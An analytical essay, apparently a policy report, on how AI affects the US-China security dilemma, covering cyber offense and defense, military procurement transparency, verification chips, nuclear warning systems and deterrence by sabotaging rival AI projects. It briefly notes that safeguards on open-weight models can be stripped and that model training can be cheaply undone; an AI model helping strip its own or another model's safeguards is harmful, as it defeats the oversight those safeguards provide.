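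Open-weight models are a bigger problem for access restrictions, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that they were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organizations used different tests, so their estimates do not show whether the gap widened after July.

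If a lag of six to seven months holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by around June 2027. This matters most for criminals and smaller states. China's government has its own skilled hackers and can presumably use unreleased Chinese models, so restrictions on American models may hold it back for less time than the published lag suggests.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded in June that it was already too late to keep these capabilities from malicious users. This is too pessimistic if the aim is only to delay those users' access, because six months is a long time for a software company that knows what to fix.

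### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use a model that finds flaws to repair them, and have done so on a large scale. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with speeding up both the discovery and the repair of flaws. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AISI also used advanced models to find and fix several configuration errors in its own cloud systems, and got its best results from exercises that involved more human effort.

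Software fixes also help attackers until users install them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to the Firefox browser to create working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company that fixes its software in public therefore has to deliver the fixes quickly.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's computer, but a hospital or an air defense unit has to test each change to its systems first, because a bad repair could do as much harm as an intruder.

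For months, the predicted wave of attacks did not come. In September and early November, officials saw record numbers of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. This suggests that attacks using AI have so far mostly harmed organizations that neglected basic security, and that better maintenance would have stopped many of them.

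### A lasting advantage or a temporary one

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds that AI both magnifies attacks and strengthens defense. Which effect is larger will depend heavily on how fast defenders make repairs during their head start.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a country's important software, and defenders get it some months before attackers get an equivalent. The table shows how many flaws remain when the attackers catch up.

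| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | After a six-month head start | After a four-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 118 | 240 |
| 10% | 531 | 656 |

Losing two months of head start doubles the exposure of the fast defender. The slow defender is badly exposed either way and would gain more from faster repairs than from a longer head start. Early access therefore most helps organizations that are already good at maintenance, and those organizations do not suffer most of the attacks now.

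Each better model starts the process again by finding flaws that its predecessors missed. Attackers' advantage will fade only if defenders remove flaws faster than new code, much of it now written by AI, adds them. The thousand repairs to Linux in one month could mean that the flaws are running out, or that there were many more than anyone had thought. If RAND is right that AI will lead to cleaner code, fewer new flaws will appear.

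The advantage is probably temporary for widely used software with a competent developer, but for old equipment it may last as long as the equipment does. Slayton notes that industrial control systems and older computers are hard to update, and Buchanan notes that manufacturers stop supporting some of them. Military forces keep ships and aircraft in service for decades, so they may have this problem for longer than technology companies do.

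### Which of Jervis's worlds this is

With AI, cyberspace currently looks most like Jervis's world 1, in which offense has the advantage and an offensive posture looks like a defensive one. Victims cannot tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack, and attackers can use AI more freely than many defenders. A military that depends on its networks also has something to gain by striking first.

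Slayton would object that cyberspace is too varied to have a single offense-defense balance. An old power station and a carefully guarded military network are very different targets, and a state may be strong against one rival and weak against another. Buchanan largely agreed, but replied that leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual balance, and that many leaders think offense has the advantage. His reply supports placing cyberspace in world 1 for now, even though the actual balance differs between pairs of rivals.

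This version of world 1 has been less dangerous than Europe in 1914 because states can survive most intrusions. It will become more dangerous if the United States and China build forces that cannot fight without their AI models and data links, since each would then have much more to lose from an undetected intruder.

AI-aided repair could eventually move cyberspace toward world 2, where offensive and defensive postures still look alike but defense has the advantage. Repairing one's own software, like Russia's use of a broad railroad gauge, threatens nobody. It can also make a rival safer, because American and Chinese computers both run Linux. If repair became good enough, states would have less need to hack each other in self-defense, and the second step of Buchanan's argument would be much weaker. World 4 is much less likely, because a government that finds a flaw can report it or keep it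 for an attack, and its rivals usually cannot see which it has done.

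## Whether states can read each other's AI programs and reassure each other

Much of military AI is as hard for a rival to observe as a secret stockpile of software vulnerabilities. Jervis expected states to get some warning of an attack because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to disguise. That warning depends on slow, visible procurement, but AI can make procurement fast and hard to see.

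### Why software gives little warning

Analysts can count a navy's drones in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a drone is programmed to follow a fixed route or pick its own target. Kania had this problem with Chinese drone swarms.

Software also changes quickly, and a rival that can update its own just as fast can still fall behind, because noticing a change can take longer than making it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warship takes 36 months to build, and a rival notices it after 6 months and needs another 24 to respond. The rival is ready six months before the ship is finished. Now suppose an update gives existing drones a new ability after one month of work, and the rival takes three months to notice and one to respond. The rival is three months late, although it responds 24 times as fast as it did to the warship. Even an instant response would come two months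 late.

A state has to build drones before it can use them, so its rival still gets some warning. But the rival can see the fleet without knowing what the drones will be able to do in a year.

Civilian uses also hide military ones. Jervis noted that a rival's new transport links caused more alarm if they had no commercial value, because only an army could want them. But a large data center nearly always has commercial value. A model that summarizes contracts can also summarize intercepted messages, so buying it reveals very little about the buyer's plans.

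Tests do not help much either, because a government can usually test only its own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute could measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into networks because it had the model. The PLA will not give the institute its own software to test. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since the Pentagon can download Kimi. But if the PLA trained Kimi further on military data, the Pentagon would not have a copy of the resulting model.

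Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a worried government would need to check that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not do something dangerous, and that its rival has no others. The second check might require tracking computing power across a whole country to rule out a secret data center.

### Who supplies the Chinese military

Contracts are one of the better sources of information about a foreign military. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). Of the 1,560 winners named in the notices, they looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

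| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

"Nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The old defense industry still gets the big contracts, and eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned firms or institutes with military ties.

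In 2018 Kania thought China's military-civil fusion policy had been a mixed success. These figures suggest that it has since gone better, although McFaul and colleagues cannot tell whether the policy caused the improvement. China's civilian technology sector grew enormously over the same years, and many of these firms might have looked for military customers anyway.

Some suppliers would be hard to identify as military from their names. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of Chinese universities rated "low risk," won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles analyze their surroundings. Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete weapon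 system. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts for work such as speech translation and decision support. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, which had a partnership with MIT in 2018, until iFlytek sold its shares in 2021. The new owners included iFlytek executives.

The notices are better evidence of who supplies the PLA than of what it can do. One lists an award of almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm," a description that a foreign analyst can learn almost nothing from. Classified contracts are missing, as are many notices from early 2023, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price.

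The prices that do appear total $535.5 million over two years. Georgetown's earlier estimate, from contracts awarded in 2020, was more than $1.6 billion a year, about six times as much per year. The PLA's spending on AI is unlikely to have fallen by five-sixths. The PLA may have become more secretive, or the two studies may have counted different things. Growth is a little easier to judge. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, but by their own counts it is 20 percent.

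Before awarding contracts, the PLA also publishes requests for what it wants to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds these "strikingly explicit," probably because the PLA is trying to reach companies that do not usually work for it. Military-civil fusion may therefore make Chinese plans easier to read, even as it makes Chinese suppliers harder to identify. But most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which leaves foreign governments little time to react.

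A Chinese analyst studying the American military has a similar problem. The Pentagon has given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Hegseth has set a 30-day target for putting new commercial models into service, so the analyst has to treat any new model from these companies as a possible military system a month after its release. Patell and Guest quote a study which found that, after AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. That view was mostly mistaken in 2016, when the program played go, but it would be less mistaken now.

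The mixing of civilian and military suppliers also makes sanctions harder to target. Most of the new Chinese suppliers are not under American sanctions. If the United States sanctions only the old defense firms, the PLA can buy elsewhere, but restricting hundreds of ordinary companies and universities would give Chinese leaders more reason to think the United States wants to hold back China as a whole.

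Broad restrictions would also cut off a source of information. After a 2024 congressional report on research ties, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua. Both Chinese universities later appeared in CSET's data, with 15 and 7 contracts respectively, so the worry about these ties had some basis. But researchers who work together also learn what the other country is good at, and Meserole warned in 2018 that separating the two countries' technology would leave each with less information about the other.

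### What outsiders can still see

AI is not all software, and its physical parts are hard to hide.

| What a rival can observe | What it can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many a country makes and imports | Who uses them, and for what |
| Data centers | Their location, size and power supply | Which programs run there |
| Drones, ships and vehicles | How many there are, how far they can go and where they are based | What their software lets them do |
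| Published rules of use | What commanders are supposed to do | Whether they will do it in a war |

These observations help a state rule out some of what a rival could be doing. A country with few chips cannot run millions of AI agents at once, however good its software. Knowing such limits should curb the overestimates that can keep an arms build-up going. In the earlier illustration, the build-up still levelled off if both sides overestimated by less than 25 percent.

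Public estimates of computing power are still imprecise. The top of Epoch AI's range for the Horinger data center is 74 percent above its central estimate, and a cautious planner might assume the higher figure. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. It also proposes building a "fully verifiable data center," where engineers could work out how inspectors might check what the machines are doing.

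Governments can also agree to limit weapons that they can observe. Two states could cap the number of long-range drones each keeps within reach of the other, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. But drones are easier to hide and faster to build than battleships, and the United States and China would both want exceptions for Taiwan.

### Why reassurance is expensive

Even with a perfect count of China's chips, the United States would not know what China wants them for. Political scientists have therefore looked for acts that reveal intentions. A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because a state planning aggression would lose too much by imitating it. A speech about peace is not a costly signal, since an aggressor can give the same speech.

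Montgomery objects that a peaceful state can prove its motives only by giving up things it might need if its rival turned out to be greedy, so the most convincing acts are also the most dangerous. For example, if the United States moved its long-range drones from Japan back to California, China would have less reason to fear an attack on its bases, but the drones would arrive late if China invaded Taiwan.

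Montgomery thinks states find it no easier to show peaceful motives in Jervis's world 4, where defense has the advantage and differs visibly from offense. When defense works so well, greedy states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to set itself apart. States can show their motives safely only if observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. A peaceful state can then choose defensive weapons without leaving itself exposed, while a greedy one still has reason to choose offensive weapons. Montgomery illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

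AI is unlikely to create the conditions for the United States and China to reassure each other. Software makes offense and defense harder to tell apart, and the offense-defense balance around Taiwan is probably not neutral, because the surrounding water gives an advantage to whoever holds the island.

### How a powerful state might bind itself

Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which the United States may be about to develop AI that would let it destroy other governments at will. They ask how it could persuade those governments that it would not do so. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed the United States was about to gain one might start a war to prevent it. They divide costly signals into four kinds.

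| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Property handed to a third party |

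In this case, a state cannot prove its restraint by spending money now. Suppose an aggressive state values dominance at 100, a restrained one gains nothing from it, and either would lose 50 in a preventive war. The restrained state would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. The aggressive state would pay up to 150, because it would also get to dominate everyone afterward, so it can afford any signal the restrained state can. The numbers are invented, but the result follows from Patell and Guest's model, and installment costs fail for the same reason.

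Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking a promise is big enough. If the penalty is 120, even the aggressive state keeps its promise, since dominance is worth only 100. Its rival still cannot tell which kind of state it is dealing with, but can rely on the promise either way. If the penalty is 80, the aggressive state breaks its promise and gains 20.

It would be hard to find anyone who could impose a penalty of 120 on a state that powerful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it, and other governments might have no leverage left. Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest worry that a government that sincerely promised restraint might change its mind once dominance was within reach, or that a new government might replace it. Jervis had made the second point about ordinary states, whose leaders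 cannot bind their successors.

Their more hopeful argument is that a real rival would be uncertain about several things at once, so even a rather weak reassuring signal can matter when that rival is close to acting. Suppose China thought there was a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined probability would be 32 percent. If the attack China feared would be four times as bad as a preventive war, China would start that war whenever the combined probability exceeded 25 percent. Reassurance that lowered the chance of the United States using its advantage from 80 to 60 percent would bring the combined probability down to 24 percent, just below that threshold.

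Their practical proposals for the near future are mostly of this weaker kind:

- **Rules for AI models.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But training does not always make a model follow such a document, and anyone with access to the model's weights can cheaply undo it.
- **Fewer secrets from Congress.** The Pentagon could stop using its most restrictive form of secrecy, under which only a few members of Congress learn about a program, for weapons developed with powerful AI.
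- **Limits on the president.** Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording would matter a great deal, since an earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might be over in an afternoon with no soldiers in it.

Patell and Guest admit that measures like these could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced new rules for weapons invented by AI, China might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

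They also discuss more speculative mechanisms, such as the United States keeping many of its AI chips in another country, using them remotely, and losing them if it attacked someone. This would create a reducible cost, since the chips would stay useful the whole time. But a state with overwhelming military power might take the chips back, although it would have to do so during its attack, before the host country could destroy them.

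Weapons could also contain software that lets them fire only after an enemy attacks. Both sides would then have a motive to fool the software, one to unlock its own weapons and the other to keep its enemy's locked. A geographical limit would be more reliable, because software can determine a missile's location much more easily than who started the war. Either limit would reassure the other side only if that side also believed that no unrestricted weapons were hidden elsewhere.

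Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. Their proposals cover only American restraint. They leave to future research how China might make similar commitments and whether the two countries could do more together than alone.

### Chips that report on their own use

Most of these promises would be more credible if a rival could check them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose giving each AI chip a second processor, sealed inside a tamper-resistant case, that could confirm what the chip had been used for or block certain uses. A government could then show that it was following an agreement without handing over its models.

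Both countries would have to trust the second processor. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of secretly weakening two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to be wary of an American design. The two countries could design the processor together and justify every choice. Or they could put two processors in each device, one from each country, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the cost of the security features from about 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent, which is cheap for arms control.

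The factories would also need on-site inspectors from both sides, who would take apart perhaps one device in a thousand to look for tampering. If 1,000 altered devices entered production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Sampling works best against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because that takes a great many chips. Stealing a finished model from the system might require only one altered device, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want tracking of chips, random distribution to customers and help from intelligence agencies.

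A more basic problem is that millions of existing chips have no such processor, and a state could stockpile them before an agreement began. Governments would have to register the old chips and decide which kinds count as relevant to AI. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably leave out consumer graphics chips, but such a chip might be enough to guide a drone. The system therefore suits large models in data centers better than weapons on a battlefield. Patell and Guest note that the technology may still need several years of development.

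This proposal is also politically difficult. It requires the United States and China to inspect each other's chip production and perhaps design parts of the chips together, but American policy is to deny China the best chips. A government that fears Chinese engineers will learn from a finished Nvidia chip is unlikely to let them inspect the factory.

### From proposals to summits

Other proposals are much less demanding. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (Imbrie and Kania, 2019) suggests practical steps for the United States, China and Russia. The three countries would first agree on definitions, so that their officials mean the same thing by words like "autonomous." Unofficial experts would then meet to discuss technical problems, sometimes with officials. Later, the countries could develop shared methods for testing AI systems, and their militaries might eventually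 take part.

CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* suggests that governments might share techniques for preventing accidents, as the United States had offered to share its locks for nuclear weapons. To illustrate the danger, it describes a hypothetical accident in which Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia hoped to have by 2027, gets lost in another country's waters.

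According to Gupta's (2020) *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, the summarized paper also considers a version of the Open Skies treaty for AI. The original treaty let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, and the United States was leaving it in 2020. The comparison is limited because a program, unlike an airfield, can't be photographed from a plane.

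The main drawback, which Imbrie and Kania acknowledged, is that a rival that learns how to make its AI more reliable may put better weapons into service sooner. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which companies do to make models safer but which can also train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. Tests have a similar problem, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), because working out how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen is close to working out how to build a model that can. Carnegie still considers methods of testing for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could share.

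*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares several fields and finds that verification research may be particularly well suited to cooperation. This is a sensible place to start, because neither side gains much from a verification method that only it trusts.

The two governments took up some of these ideas when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their written statements side by side. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The two countries are evidently still some way from the common vocabulary that Imbrie and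 Kania wanted as a first step. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

A channel of this kind could be useful if an American drone strayed into Chinese waters because of a software fault. An American officer could call to explain, and the Chinese side could hold its fire while the drone turned back. But a state testing its rival's defenses could make the same call, so China would have to judge the explanation mostly by what the drone did next. The dialogue commits the two sides to exchanging views, which is much less than sharing tests or letting in inspectors.

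The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This was one American official's oral account, and Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

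China said in its account of Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Xi had made much the same point in Washington two months earlier, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), so the statement may not be a new concession.

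A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. It covered only that decision, which neither government wanted to hand to a machine anyway. Bessent's version covers far more and is vaguer as a result. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Under its wording, both armies could keep doing most of what they already do. An officer who approves a thousand AI-chosen targets with one click is "involved" in the decision, and a drone that picks out a single truck is probably not taking "major" military action.

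Either government could also break the agreement without the other noticing, since satellites can't show whether a person in a command post is making a decision or just watching. The agreement therefore gives each side little evidence of the other's intentions, because a government that planned to break it could have agreed to it just as easily. Publishing it would still help a little, even if neither side could check compliance. If each government wrote down what "major" and "involved" mean in its own rules, abandoning those rules later would be more embarrassing, and an officer who objected to removing people from a decision could cite them.

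## Faster decisions, nuclear forces and the incentive to strike first

AI could turn a crisis into a war by leaving people no time to decide, even if governments have promised to keep them involved in military decisions. It could also make nuclear forces easier to find, which would give their owner a reason to use them early, or convince a government that it must attack before a rival's AI project succeeds. Any of these would damage strategic stability, a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis and war starts only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

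### Less time to judge

The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the problem of speed in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Armed forces want AI partly because it would let them act faster than an opponent can respond. A government facing a faster opponent might fear losing a conventional war, or its leaders, before it could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or authorize field commanders in advance to fire. Both measures protect it against a surprise attack, but they also mean that a false alarm could lead it to attack its rival.

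The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz fears that a country that trusted an AI system completely might remove the watch officer, or that a future officer might defer to the machine.

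How believable an alarm is depends on how likely an attack already seemed. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only a 1 percent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real. So anything that makes a surprise attack more plausible, including a rival's new AI weapons, also makes false alarms more dangerous. Even if the sensors stay the same, officers have more reason to believe them.

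Developers would have to train AI warning systems on simulated nuclear attacks because no large set of real ones exists. An enemy might learn how to fool a system trained this way.

Some governments may still see advantages in automation. According to most accounts, Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves people less control. If so, a weak state has a reason to want a machine that it cannot easily stop.

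### How AI could give time back

AI can also speed up the steps before a decision. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need 10 minutes to detect and confirm the launch, and sending out orders takes another 10, leaders have 10 minutes to think. Software that cut detection and confirmation to 4 minutes would give them 16. But if the rival built a missile that arrived in 20 minutes, leaders would have only 6 minutes even with the software.

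A second opinion could be more valuable than the extra minutes. In the crisis example, suppose an independent AI system checks each alarm and is right 99 percent of the time about both real attacks and false alarms. If it finds no attack, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent, which might be enough to persuade a president to wait. But this benefit depends on the systems being independent. If the same flaw causes both to make the same error, the second system makes leaders more confident without giving them new information.

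Horowitz gives other reasons to think the danger may be exaggerated. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders generally want to keep control of escalation. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon committed to keeping a person in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hegseth's impatience with testing weakens this argument a little, although waiving rules for an office assistant is very different from waiving them for nuclear warning systems.

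In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) considers how AI might calm a crisis by detecting threats more reliably, helping diplomats understand a rival's limits, training leaders in realistic simulations, or helping inspectors verify arms control agreements. She argues that these uses would not make deterrence more stable under present conditions, because they require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust.

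That is a good objection to tools that rivals would have to share, but a weaker one to early warning, since a government that correctly dismisses a false alarm makes its rival safer whether or not they trust each other. Zatsepina's firm "no" is also stronger than the evidence supports. She describes her analysis as conceptual, and Horowitz thinks there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

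### People who trust the machine

In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants monitored a set of instruments with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer, while others worked without it. The unaided group did better. People with the computer showed what psychologists call automation bias. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

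Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting through a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were prone to trust it too much, and greater knowledge reduced the problem. The results suggest that training could help, and that the most dangerous users may be senior officials who have had only a briefing on AI.

People can also trust a machine too little. In a survey about a decade ago, soldiers calling for air support preferred an aircraft with a pilot to a drone, even when the two had the same capabilities. Horowitz describes a rough cycle in which users first expect too much of a new technology, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about the right amount. He thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Too much distrust is also risky, because an officer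 might ignore a sound system that correctly identifies a false alarm.

These experiments show that keeping a person in the loop, as Biden and Xi promised for nuclear weapons in Lima, does not guarantee independent judgment, although none of them put nuclear officers under the pressure of a real crisis.

Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less reason it has to risk automating its nuclear forces. He expects a state with secure nuclear forces to keep its warning and launch procedures fairly old-fashioned, and one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Authoritarian leaders may have a further motive, since automation makes them less dependent on people who might refuse an order out of disloyalty. If he is right, AI that threatens a rival's submarines or missiles also makes the rival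 more likely to automate its warning systems with AI.

### Finding submarines and missile launchers

Jervis thought nuclear weapons could ease the security dilemma. A state could not block a nuclear attack, but it could deter one if enough of its own weapons survived to retaliate, and two rivals could both have that ability. Missile submarines suited this purpose especially well because they were very hard to find and their missiles in the 1970s were accurate enough to destroy cities but not protected missile silos. A state could therefore build them without threatening its rival's ability to retaliate. American submarine missiles have since become accurate enough to threaten silos too, so such a fleet no longer looks purely defensive.

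Anti-submarine forces bring the security dilemma back. In Jervis's hypothetical example of world 3, both sides could find each other's submarines. A peaceful state could show restraint by leaving its rival's submarines alone. But it would not want to rely only on its rival's fear of retaliation for protection, and it might not see why its search for submarines alarmed anyone. Jervis thought this situation unlikely, but he could easily see it leading to a spiral.

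AI could make this unlikely situation more likely. Horowitz describes how states might place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out a submarine's sound. The US Navy's research office has worked on AI that tracks submarines better than people can. On land, drones could watch for the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and software could combine their images with other intelligence almost instantly.

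He doubts that this will be enough. Underwater drones have to run quietly on little power, and they can't easily send messages through seawater. Covering even the passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a huge number of sensors. Progress therefore depends on batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

Mobile missiles have a different advantage in that they can move while a weapon is on its way. In a hypothetical example, a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour across open country and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers. If each warhead destroys everything within 3 kilometers, the attacker needs roughly 44 of them to cover the circle, so knowing where the launcher was half an hour ago is not much use by itself. If the missile arrives in 6 minutes, the circle shrinks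 to 50 square kilometers and 2 warheads nearly cover it. Roads would also make the search easier, and a weapon that received new directions in flight could do much better.

An attacker also has to succeed almost every time. The table assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each target and that one success does not affect the next.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 mobile launchers | Chance of destroying both of 2 submarines at sea |
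|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 0.01% | 81% |
| 99% | 37% | 98% |

A large, varied nuclear force would be very hard to disarm even with excellent AI, but a country with only two submarines at sea and no other nuclear weapons would become vulnerable much sooner as AI improved. China is not in that position because it also has land-based missiles, but its smaller submarine fleet gives it more reason than the United States to worry about better tracking.

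Independence is the weakest assumption in the table, because a single breakthrough in tracking or flaw in the launchers' communications could expose many of them at once. A government cannot rule this out through its own tests, since it does not know everything its rival can do. It may therefore send its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis or put them on higher alert, which its rival could easily read as preparation for an attack.

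### Attacking a rival's AI before it is finished

A state may also attack because it expects to be much weaker later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether artificial general intelligence could give states a reason to go to war, to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the temptation to strike first could help keep the peace. It says that AI projects are easy to sabotage and that the major powers already have the means and the motive to do it. If each state expects its rivals to wreck any attempt to build a superintelligence that would dominate them, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It presents MAIM as a standoff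 that may soon exist, not as a call to attack anyone.

A state carrying out the threatened sabotage might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's model, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb the rival's data centers only as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers this kind of deterrence to a race because each side slows the other down instead of speeding up. A slower pace would also leave more time to learn how to control the technology.

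*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters. The saboteurs carried out their attacks, and neither Germany nor Iran could reply with nuclear weapons. The United States also used cyber sabotage against the nuclear program of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons today.

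The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| When a state must act on its threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What it reacts to | Nuclear explosions | An estimate of what a rival's AI will soon be able to do |
| What it loses by waiting | Little, if its forces can survive | Perhaps its last chance |
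| What better protection does | Secure missiles remove the need to hurry | Secure data centers make the threat fail |

A state with secure nuclear forces, such as submarines, can wait to see whether an alarm was real, which reduces the pressure to move first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) restores some of that pressure because it relies on sabotaging a rival's AI project, and a state that waits for proof may act too late.

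It also requires each side to see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on both sides having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. Satellites cannot show what a data center is training, so a state may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. China has few very large data centers, so it may feel more exposed to threats of sabotage than the United States does.

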